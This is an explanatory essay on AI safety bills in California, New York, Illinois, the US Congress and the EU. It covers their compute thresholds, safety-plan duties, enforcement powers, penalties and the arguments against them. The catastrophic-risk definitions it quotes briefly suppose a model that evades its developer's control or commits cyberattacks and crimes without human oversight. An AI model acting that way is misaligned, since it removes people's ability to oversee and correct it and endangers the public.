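# Why enforcement and legal duties in AI safety bills are opposed

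## What AI safety bills require and how they are enforced

AI safety bills are proposed laws that put legal duties on the companies building the most capable AI systems and give a public authority the power to enforce those duties. California's legislature passed an early and fiercely contested example, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws. The European Union's rules for the same class of models began to apply in August 2025. In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the US House of Representatives.

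Most of the argument about AI safety bills is over which companies they cover, what those companies have to do and disclose, who checks on them, who can take them to court and how early, and what the penalties are.

### Frontier models and catastrophic harm

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators instead use the amount of computation used to train the model. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, through arithmetic operations that a company can count. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days of continuous work to reach it. California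 and New York use the same threshold. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that amount. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a model above the threshold, though the federal bill and some others also include companies that have only started training one.

The harms in view are rare and very large. In the FRONTIER Act, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to take one of a few forms:

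- the model gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's law has the same casualty and damage figures. The June 2024 version of SB 1047, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), used the term "critical harm" and a lower damage figure of $500 million. A biased hiring tool or a faked video falls outside all of these definitions, however much it harms the people concerned. The EU's concept of systemic risk is broader and includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

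### Who is covered and what they must do

Most of these laws sort frontier developers by size. New York reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the same threshold California uses, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, sets thresholds for both revenue and spending. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months; the thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. A young company that had spent $2 billion and earned $100 million would therefore count as large under the federal bill but would not face New York's heavier duties.

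A duty is something the law requires a person or company to do or not do. New York requires a large developer to publish a safety plan, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework. It sets out the level of capability at which the company considers a model dangerous, how the company tests for that level, what it does when a model reaches it, how it protects the weights from theft, and how it responds to incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish such a framework, and New York likewise treats a developer's failure to follow its own framework as a violation. A company's promise to follow its published plan therefore becomes legally binding.

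A duty to follow one's own plan does not specify how cautious the plan must be. A law can set that level with a standard of care, the level of caution against which a court or regulator judges a developer's conduct. Drivers, for example, must take the care a reasonable driver would take. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 set a demanding standard. It required a developer to have a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it prohibited the developer from releasing a model that did pose such a risk. Legislators amended the bill again before the veto. California's SB 53 and New York's amended act mostly require a company to state its own thresholds and keep to them.

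The FRONTIER Act defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this is the benchmark for outside assessors. The bill does not impose a general ban on releasing models that fall short of it.

### Disclosure and outside checks

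Besides the framework, developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why. Some information goes only to the government. Under both New York's law and the federal bill, large developers send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

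Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours in New York and under the federal bill, and within 15 days in California. The definitions of an incident also differ. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers must report the theft of a model's weights even if no one is hurt, while New York requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether a developer follows its safety plan or the law. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires one, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of whether each large developer followed its safety plan. Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body with a federal licence, to assess whether the plan and safeguards are good enough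 and report at least every six months.

### Who enforces, when, and with what sanction

The main enforcer in the American measures is an attorney general, the chief legal officer of a state or of the federal government, who can sue a developer. The FRONTIER Act would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. State attorneys general could opt in, receive the confidential reports and bring their own cases under the federal law. In an explainer on an earlier draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defended this arrangement as a way to keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

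The usual sanction is a civil penalty, a fine that the state recovers without a criminal conviction. The FRONTIER Act sets it at up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a new violation, so a developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe as much as $30 million. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 1047, in its June 2024 form, capped the fine at 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and at 30 per cent for a repeat violation. The EU can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

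An attorney general may also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. For example, a judge could order a developer to hand over records it had refused to show its auditor.

Fines are paid to the state, whereas liability is the obligation to compensate people harmed by one's conduct or product. For example, if a developer's carelessness let its model shut down a hospital's computers, a court might order the company to pay the patients who were harmed. New York's act gives private individuals no new right to sue. The FRONTIER Act leaves generally applicable state law in place, and the only immunity from lawsuits it creates is for licensed verifiers, not developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat put forward a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

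Pre-harm enforcement is legal action against a developer for breaking a duty before anyone has been hurt. It can be as mild as a fine for a missing safety plan or as severe as an order to shut down a model. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 allowed courts to order a shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The FRONTIER Act would give a comparable power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination and would ordinarily last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a fresh finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

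A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

In the United States, a federal AI law could also displace state laws, which is called preemption. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the clause targets. Floor preemption displaces only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. If Congress set a 72-hour reporting deadline as a floor, a state could keep a 24-hour deadline but not a 15-day one.

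### The main measures

| Measure | Date | Position in early December 2026 | Enforcer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 | Never became law | State Attorney General, had it passed |
| California SB 53 | Governor signed it, September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | State Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Governor signed it, December 2025, and signed the amended version, March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | State Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services takes the filings and can levy small daily fines |
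| Illinois SB 315 | Governor signed it, July 2026 | Enacted | State Attorney General |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Sponsors introduced it, July 2026 | Pending in the House; sponsors are rewriting it | US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in; Secretary of Commerce for emergency orders |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Act entered into force, August 2024 | Duties apply since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |

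Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people use them. The RAISE Act changed after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, through amendments she had negotiated that brought it closer to California's SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act is the least settled entry. It descends from the Great American AI Act, a broader 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees the same day. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that changes the preemption clause to floor preemption, but the full text had still not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January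 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of that Congress in the midterm elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### Two kinds of opposition

A provision-specific objection targets a named part of a bill and could be met by changing that part. When the FRONTIER Act came out, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, welcomed several changes from the earlier draft but complained that state laws would lose their force at once while the market for outside verifiers would take years to build. Congress could meet that complaint by delaying preemption. General opposition is opposition to any binding rules on AI development, so no redrafting can meet it. It is harder to identify,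 because someone who flatly rejects one bill may still accept other rules. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a state bill on frontier models, and considered it "an unfixable bill", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Yet in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so the letter alone is not enough to tell whether officials objected to the duties or to a state imposing them. One speaker may also hold both positions. A trade association that wants no binding rules at all can still have a precise complaint about a 72-hour reporting deadline, and the complaint may be correct.

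## The duty to prevent catastrophic harm, and who owes it

SB 1047's central provision was a duty to keep a frontier model from helping to cause a catastrophe. The bill's author, Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, changed the wording of that duty twice between March and August 2024. Opponents' letters from those months therefore address different versions, and some of their complaints were right about one version but wrong about the next.

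According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March version of the bill required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to one, even after other people had modified it. A coalition of trade associations called this a catch-22 because, as they read the bill, a developer could not train a model until it had passed tests that can only be run after training. The committee's staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill, which only required the developer to decide whether it could make the determination. Developers that could not, which the staff thought would be most of them, could still train their models under a set of safeguards.

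By June, Wiener had replaced the determination with "reasonable assurance". The bill's only explanation of that phrase was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. In August he changed it to "reasonable care". Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups sponsoring the bill. He wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the reason for the change was that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm.

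A developer who gives assurance vouches for how the model will turn out, whereas a duty to take care concerns the developer's own conduct. A company can take care and still produce a dangerous model.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to Newsom, also listed four "relevant but not conclusive" factors for courts to consider when judging a developer's care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risk. The comparison with competitors gave a developer a fairly firm benchmark, since the bill made every covered company publish its protocol. But matching competitors would not guarantee that a court found the developer's care adequate, because American courts have long refused to let an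 industry set its own standard. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although few tug owners supplied them.

The August amendments changed the ban on release much less. The final text still forbade release, and any use much beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. That clause does not mention care, so a developer that tested as well as anyone could but missed something would have met its duty of care and might still have broken the ban. A court might have read "unreasonable" to include what the developer could have known, but the text does not settle this. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with a similar ban, which forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing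 so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's amendments removed that ban.

### "Reasonable" and the arithmetic of negligence

Critics often complained that "reasonable assurance" was vague. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that work on openly available software and models, wrote to Wiener on 8 August that the definition was open-ended and asked him to work out with developers and academics what the legislature wanted. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had made the same point six days earlier, adding that courts can strike down vague laws, particularly those with criminal penalties. The bill then required an officer to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury. The firm feared that officers would list every risk their lawyers could think of, which would make the certificates useless. The August amendments removed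 the perjury penalty.

Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee defended the bill against most of the industry's criticism but conceded that the language was "arguably overly vague". A single reasonableness test is ordinary, but this bill used "reasonable" in a great many of its definitions and standards.

Supporters answered that courts apply the word "reasonable" every day. California's Civil Code holds people responsible for injuries caused by a "want of ordinary care or skill", without listing what ordinary care includes, and juries apply that standard to surgeons and lorry drivers. Calvin likewise defended "reasonable care" as the most common standard in existing liability law. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that litigation could give the bill's terms a meaning over time, but worried that developers would have to guess what they meant in the years before that.

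How much of a guess it would be is easier to see with numbers. American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept someone aboard. A person owes a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss:

B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

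Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on extra safeguards against misuse of a new model, and that the misuse would cause a loss of $500 million, the damage figure in SB 1047. The safeguards are worth more than they cost if they cut the risk of that loss by more than 1 percentage point, because 1 per cent of $500 million is $5 million. A cut from 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent is worth $7.5 million, so a developer who skips the safeguards is negligent. A reasonable developer can do without them if they would only cut the risk from 0.3 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is worth $1 million.

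Everybody in the dispute could accept that arithmetic, but they disagreed about P. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, told Newsom that the harms were theoretical, since nobody had used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. Wiener, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Wiener also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified such weapons as a potential threat from their models. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in the US House, thought federal control of the physical tools needed to make such weapons was a better defence. If they were right, a model developer's precautions would lower the risk by less than Wiener supposed.

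All of these claims were about the models of 2024, so a court hearing a later case would have to consider the question again, with little evidence. A jury deciding whether a driver braked too late can draw on a century of road accidents, but there is no accident rate for a catastrophe that has never happened, and two honest experts' estimates of its likelihood can easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

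Bigger losses make this worse. If the loss is $50 billion, developers owe the same $5 million precaution if it cuts the risk by at least 0.01 of a percentage point, and it is hard to imagine a test that could show whether it does. A supporter of the bill can take this to mean that developers owe nearly every precaution they can afford, while an opponent can take it to mean that the standard has no upper limit. The FRONTIER Act's benchmark, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, has the same gap. So the vagueness complaint has some force even against "reasonable care", though less because of the wording than because nobody knows how much a precaution reduces the risk.

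### Immature tests and other people's misuse

Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, thought the legislature was ahead of the science. In a letter of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she told Wiener that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She wrote that developers had no standard evaluation for establishing with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm, and that the federal guidance the bill relied on did not yet exist. Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, repeated the argument to Newsom on 15 August, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo credited Wiener with adding flexibility and clarity through the amendments but still called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge".

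Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, had just issued a detailed draft on managing misuse of such models. He argued that the bill deliberately referred to evolving guidance so that it would not go out of date, and that a legislature waiting for completely clear standards will never legislate. He could also point to the commitment that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made at the White House in July 2023 to carry out internal and external security testing before release. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the US Senate that his company had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it.

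A company that has promised to test its models for help with biological weapons cannot easily argue that a legal duty to run such tests is unworkable. This answers much of the objection, but SB 1047 went beyond those promises by attaching legal consequences to whether the result was good enough. The state of the science matters to that requirement, to a degree that depends on the clause. Under a duty of care, crude methods reduce what is required of a developer, because a court asks what a reasonable developer could have found with the methods available at the time. The release ban did not explicitly make that allowance, and Lofgren's criticism applies better to the ban than to the amended duty.

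The other main complaint was that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their products. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face compared a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will type a ransom note with it. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, wrote that the bill required developers to guard against "every conceivable harm", including harm by third parties.

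The amended text was narrower than that. A harm counted only if the model caused or "materially enabled" it. The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harms from a larger piece of software to which the model did not materially contribute. Calvin explained that a developer was not responsible if a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model without the developer's help. The word processor falls outside this test because it adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's ability to write a note. The remaining dispute was over models that give malicious users help they could not readily have found elsewhere, and the bill did intend to make developers responsible for taking care to prevent harm from such help.

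### Who crosses the thresholds

These duties fell only on developers of "covered models". A model trained from scratch was covered only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power, at average cloud prices when training began. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill in June 2024, the most advanced models had been trained with roughly a tenth of that many operations, so the bill probably covered no existing model.

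Andreessen Horowitz argued that this would not last. The firm cited an estimate that training computation was growing about 4.1-fold a year, and pointed to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" weaker than a modern phone. The growth was real, and at that rate a tenfold gap closes in about 20 months, which puts the crossing at early 2026. But in making the comparison with phones, the firm overlooked the cost test. As computing got cheaper, a run of 10²⁶ operations would eventually cost less than $100 million, and the law would no longer cover it. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but not the dollar figure.

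The firm also cited three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a sign of how fast the bill's reach would grow. The bill applied that threshold only to fine-tuning, the further training of a model that was already covered. None of the three models was made by such fine-tuning, so they don't indicate how many companies the bill would have reached.

The firm had found a real gap in the bill's treatment of fine-tuning. In the version it read, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations or more became a developer with the full set of duties, whatever the fine-tuning cost. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum that no agency could change. The bill's own figures imply a price of $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, so fine-tuning at the threshold would have cost about $30 million, and the new minimum would have made little difference at first. It would have begun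 to exempt fine-tuners once prices had fallen by two thirds.

Even after this, NetChoice complained of "broad regulatory uncertainty" about which models were covered. The complaint is hard to believe for a start-up in 2024, because a company knows whether it is about to spend $100 million on one training run. It is more reasonable for 2027 and later, when the agency could have changed the computing thresholds.

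The count of operations is used to guess which models might be dangerous. The $500 million revenue test in the later California and New York laws instead identifies companies that can afford lawyers and a compliance department, which has very little to do with danger. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing falls below the revenue threshold, however capable its model is.

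### Open-weight models

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Meta did this with Llama. The 2024 letter writers mostly called such models "open source", and they thought the duty of care would burden these models much more than models that stay on a company's servers.

Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them. It cannot see what people ask the model, close the account of someone trying to make a weapon, or make users install a safer version. Strangers can fine-tune their copies with very little effort, and this can undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's training text at 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It also used OpenAI's statement that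 fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or some 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of the training text. Yet the bill left the original developer responsible for altered copies until somebody had used nearly a third of the original computation to alter them. "It is not clear that this is possible," wrote the committee's staff, who broadly approved of the bill but recommended amendments.

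A company with a closed model can keep taking precautions for years after release, by filtering requests or withdrawing the model. An open-weight developer has to take all its precautions before publication, against modifications it can only guess at. If it is still unsure, its only remaining precaution is not to publish. B in the negligence formula is then the value of the whole release to everyone who would have used it, rather than $5 million of safeguards.

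Lofgren expected developers to stop releasing open models in response, leaving smaller companies without access to systems they could never afford to build. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, told Roll Call that the bill would make anyone who creates anything responsible for "the whole chain of innovation" that follows.

Some of this opposition rested on a reading of the bill that Wiener disputed. Lofgren believed that developers would need a "kill switch" for models already in other people's hands. Wiener answered that the duty to be able to shut a model down ended when the model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz had read the definition of a shutdown more closely than either of them, and noted that it covered modified versions only if the developer controlled them but set no such limit for the original model. The final text added that limit. The drafters also, oddly, narrowed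 the definition of a modified copy so that fine-tuning for less than $10 million no longer seemed to produce one. Read literally, this change would have freed the original developer from responsibility for most altered copies. Courts probably would not have reached that result, because the bill still covered harms that the original model had "materially enabled" and still required developers to plan for later modification.

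These amendments did not remove the underlying difficulty, and probably no amendment could. Because released weights cannot be recalled, there is reason to forbid the release of any that would give real help to someone planning mass murder, and a developer whose weights would give no such help has little to fear from the ban. Lofgren came close to granting this. She wrote that the risks of publishing dangerous models might justify such a precaution but that current evidence suggested otherwise, and she cited a federal report of July 2024 that advised monitoring open-weight models and not restricting them for the time being. But that report dealt with the models then in circulation, while SB 1047 was aimed at models about ten times larger. The open-weight objection therefore depends on how well developers can test their models. A developer who could tell with confidence whether its weights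 would give such help would find the duty tolerable, but one who could not would have to choose between legal risk and keeping the weights private.

Lofgren and Eshoo also questioned whether a state ban would achieve anything, since a model published in another state is available in California over the internet almost immediately. Wiener answered that the duties applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they had trained their models. That covers the large American companies, but not a foreign laboratory that publishes weights and does no business in the state.

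### Start-ups and universities

The claim that SB 1047 would crush start-ups came in two forms, and the thresholds answer only one of them.

Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill applied to start-ups directly. Many young AI companies, including several it had invested in, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training, and the firm claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. The bill's definition of a developer does not support the second claim, because it included only people who trained or fine-tuned models above the thresholds. Raising $100 million is also different from spending $100 million on computing power for a single model, though a few very well-funded start-ups would have passed that threshold. The firm argued that these start-ups would be at a disadvantage because large companies already have lawyers, while start-ups have to hire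 them from outside. That seems right, and the later revenue tests address it.

The indirect form concerns people who build on frontier models but would never train one. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that restrictions on open development would be a "death knell" for academic AI, according to CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. Her students learn by taking open-weight models apart, and universities already have far less data and computing power than the large companies. No threshold protects these students, because they depend on companies above it to publish their models. A revenue test does not protect them either, since Meta's revenue is far above any figure a legislature would choose. Li's argument is therefore only as strong as the one about open-weight models. It depends on a forecast of how Meta and others would have behaved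 under the law, which was never tested because the bill was vetoed.

Lofgren and Eshoo objected to the thresholds because, if only a handful of very large firms have to comply, those firms will have most of the influence over how the rules develop and can use it to protect their position. They wanted small firms to have a safe way of complying with the same requirements. This is a reasonable fear about regulation in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the bill burdened start-ups. Wiener could have answered either objection by moving the threshold, but doing so would have strengthened the other.

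Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research group and now runs a venture fund, objected to regulating models at all. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a dialysis machine, and argued that it makes sense to ask whether the machine is safe but not whether the motor is. On this view no threshold can be right, because the law should regulate uses. The comparison works well for a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, but less well for the harms SB 1047 was about, since someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask the general-purpose model directly, and there is no separate application for a regulator to inspect.

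### Size as a measure of risk

Newsom's veto message is close to Ng's position. He wrote that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

The point about settings has the weakness just described. It is also a little unfair to the bill, in which the threshold decided only who had to test and plan. Release depended on the model's risk, so a developer could release a very large model that proved harmless. The drafters also had a practical reason for counting operations. The duties began before training, when developers can estimate how much computing power a model will take but nobody can yet measure what it can do.

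His warning about smaller models was the better argument, and the bill's supporters had seen the problem. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations might one day be capable of critical harm, and that models trained with 10²⁶ might prove completely harmless. Its remedy was to let a state agency revise the threshold every year from 2027.

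Events since the veto have partly supported Newsom's argument. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that by DeepSeek's own tests roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then a few months old, in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training that model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold and also below the EU's. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at less than $6 million, not counting earlier experiments, which is far below SB 1047's cost threshold too. Later that year the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had taken less training computation than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable.

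These cases show that size is a poor guide to a model's capability, but not quite that a size threshold misses the danger. R1 matched a capability that a better-funded company had reached first, and skill at mathematics is not the same as the ability to help with a weapon. A threshold set near the frontier may still catch most dangerous capabilities when they first appear, and then miss the cheaper models that later match them. The comparison is harder to make for the models of 2026, because the leading companies publish few figures and outsiders have to estimate. At the growth rate that Andreessen Horowitz quoted, those companies should have passed 10²⁶ by now.

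Newsom did not hold to the objection for long. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but imposes lighter duties. The March 2024 version of Wiener's bill had also covered models below the threshold if they could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above it on commonly used benchmarks. That would have included a small, efficient model like R1. By June the $100 million test had replaced that clause. A developer can check a dollar figure against its own accounts, whereas critics who called "reasonable" vague would have had the same complaint about "similar performance".

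## Court orders and regulators' powers before any harm

SB 1047's duties began before training, so a developer could break them without its model having hurt anyone. The powers Wiener proposed to give the state over such developers were one of the main reasons Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not support the bill in July 2024. Two years later, people who had backed SB 1047 objected just as strongly to what Anthropic proposed for such cases in federal law.

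### The Attorney General and the Frontier Model Division

Suppose a developer's safety protocol promised to test whether its model would help with biological weapons, and the developer released the model without running the test. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the June 2024 version, the developer would have sent its protocol and a yearly certificate of compliance to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in California's Government Operations Agency. The Division would have reviewed the certificates and advised the state's Attorney General on possible violations, but it could not have sued or fined anyone.

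The Attorney General could sue on "reasonable cause to believe" that the company was breaking the law, and ask the court for a fine, a temporary or permanent injunction, compensation for victims, a full shutdown, or deletion of the model and its weights. According to the committee's summary, the orders and compensation were available only in cases of harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", but the fine had no such condition. So if the company skipped a test on a model that showed no sign of danger, the state could have sought a fine but not an order to stop the model.

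The Division would have no enforcement powers, but it would still have considerable influence. It would issue standards that developers had to consider, draft model jury instructions for trials under the act, and reset the computing thresholds from 2027. It would also accredit auditors, and from 2028 developers would need a certificate from one of them to release a covered model. The committee's staff denied that this was "a state-sponsored licensing regime". They were right that no official would approve models, but a state-accredited private auditor would. The staff recognized how much power the Division would have over who was covered and how strictly, and they put a five-member board above it, with seats for industry, academia and the open-source community.

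### Anthropic's case for deterrence

In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if Wiener removed most of these provisions. The company said its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting its safety plan and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. It argued that a state agency that had never built a frontier model would probably do worse. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that officials would "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe, and that detailed rules would lock the industry into poor practices.

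Anthropic wanted the law to deter bad outcomes and let companies choose how to prevent them. Each developer would decide what to put in its safety plan and publish it. Before any harm, the state could act only against a developer that failed to write, publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or had created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a defect in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a criminal had misused the model. Anthropic also wanted courts to order "full securing" instead of deletion, which would let the developer keep a few heavily guarded copies of the weights and require it to destroy the rest.

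Anthropic's proposal kept more pre-harm enforcement than the word "deterrence" suggests. A company that skipped its own test would still have faced a lawsuit for not following its plan. The disagreement was over a developer that faithfully followed a bad plan. The June bill would have let the state fine that developer immediately, whereas under Anthropic's version the state would have had to wait until a catastrophe had happened or was imminent.

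Anthropic argued in its letter that its approach should appeal to honest sceptics, because they could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". That is the weakest line in the letter, since other people would bear nearly all of the risk.

### The August amendments

Anthropic estimated that Wiener accepted about half of what it had asked for. Calvin explained that the state could now fine a developer only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also no longer listed shutdown and deletion as remedies, and its conditions for an injunction became closer to ordinary California law.

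In June, the state needed harm or an imminent risk to get an order but not to get a fine. After August, it needed one of them to get a fine, but the bill no longer set that condition for an order. Calvin answered that Californian courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That rule protects defendants somewhat less than it seems to. In 1983, in a case about a county ordinance, the California Supreme Court held that when a law provides for injunctions and a public body will probably prove a violation, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. It is then up to the defendant to rebut that presumption. Dropping the word "shutdown" also did not clearly remove the power to order one, because an order not to offer a model has much the same effect.

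Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the Attorney General could still enforce the entire bill by injunction before any harm had occurred. It called this power much narrower than before but "still a vector for overreach".

The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency, under a board that grew from five members to nine. Anthropic was still not fully reassured. The agency's guidance to developers would not be binding, but its rules for auditors would be, and auditors would check whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". The agency might therefore use those rules to define reasonable care. Anthropic found the wording ambiguous but did not expect it to cause unnecessary enforcement. By then, much of its objection was about the officials who would apply the bill rather than the text, and it thought the burdens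 would be manageable if those officials were judicious. It concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

### A developer that cannot pay for the harm

Deterrence works only if the developer expects to pay for the harm it causes. It may not expect to, because a company can lose no more than it owns, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The company therefore has little reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times its assets or a hundred times.

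Take a developer worth $10 billion whose model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. A precaution that removes the risk for $300 million is plainly worth taking. But the developer can pay at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is 1 per cent of that, or $100 million. It saves $200 million by refusing the precaution. In general, if p is the probability of the harm, L its size and A the developer's assets, the developer expects to pay:

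p × (the smaller of A and L)

Any precaution against this risk that costs between $100 million and $1 billion is worth the money for society but not for the company.

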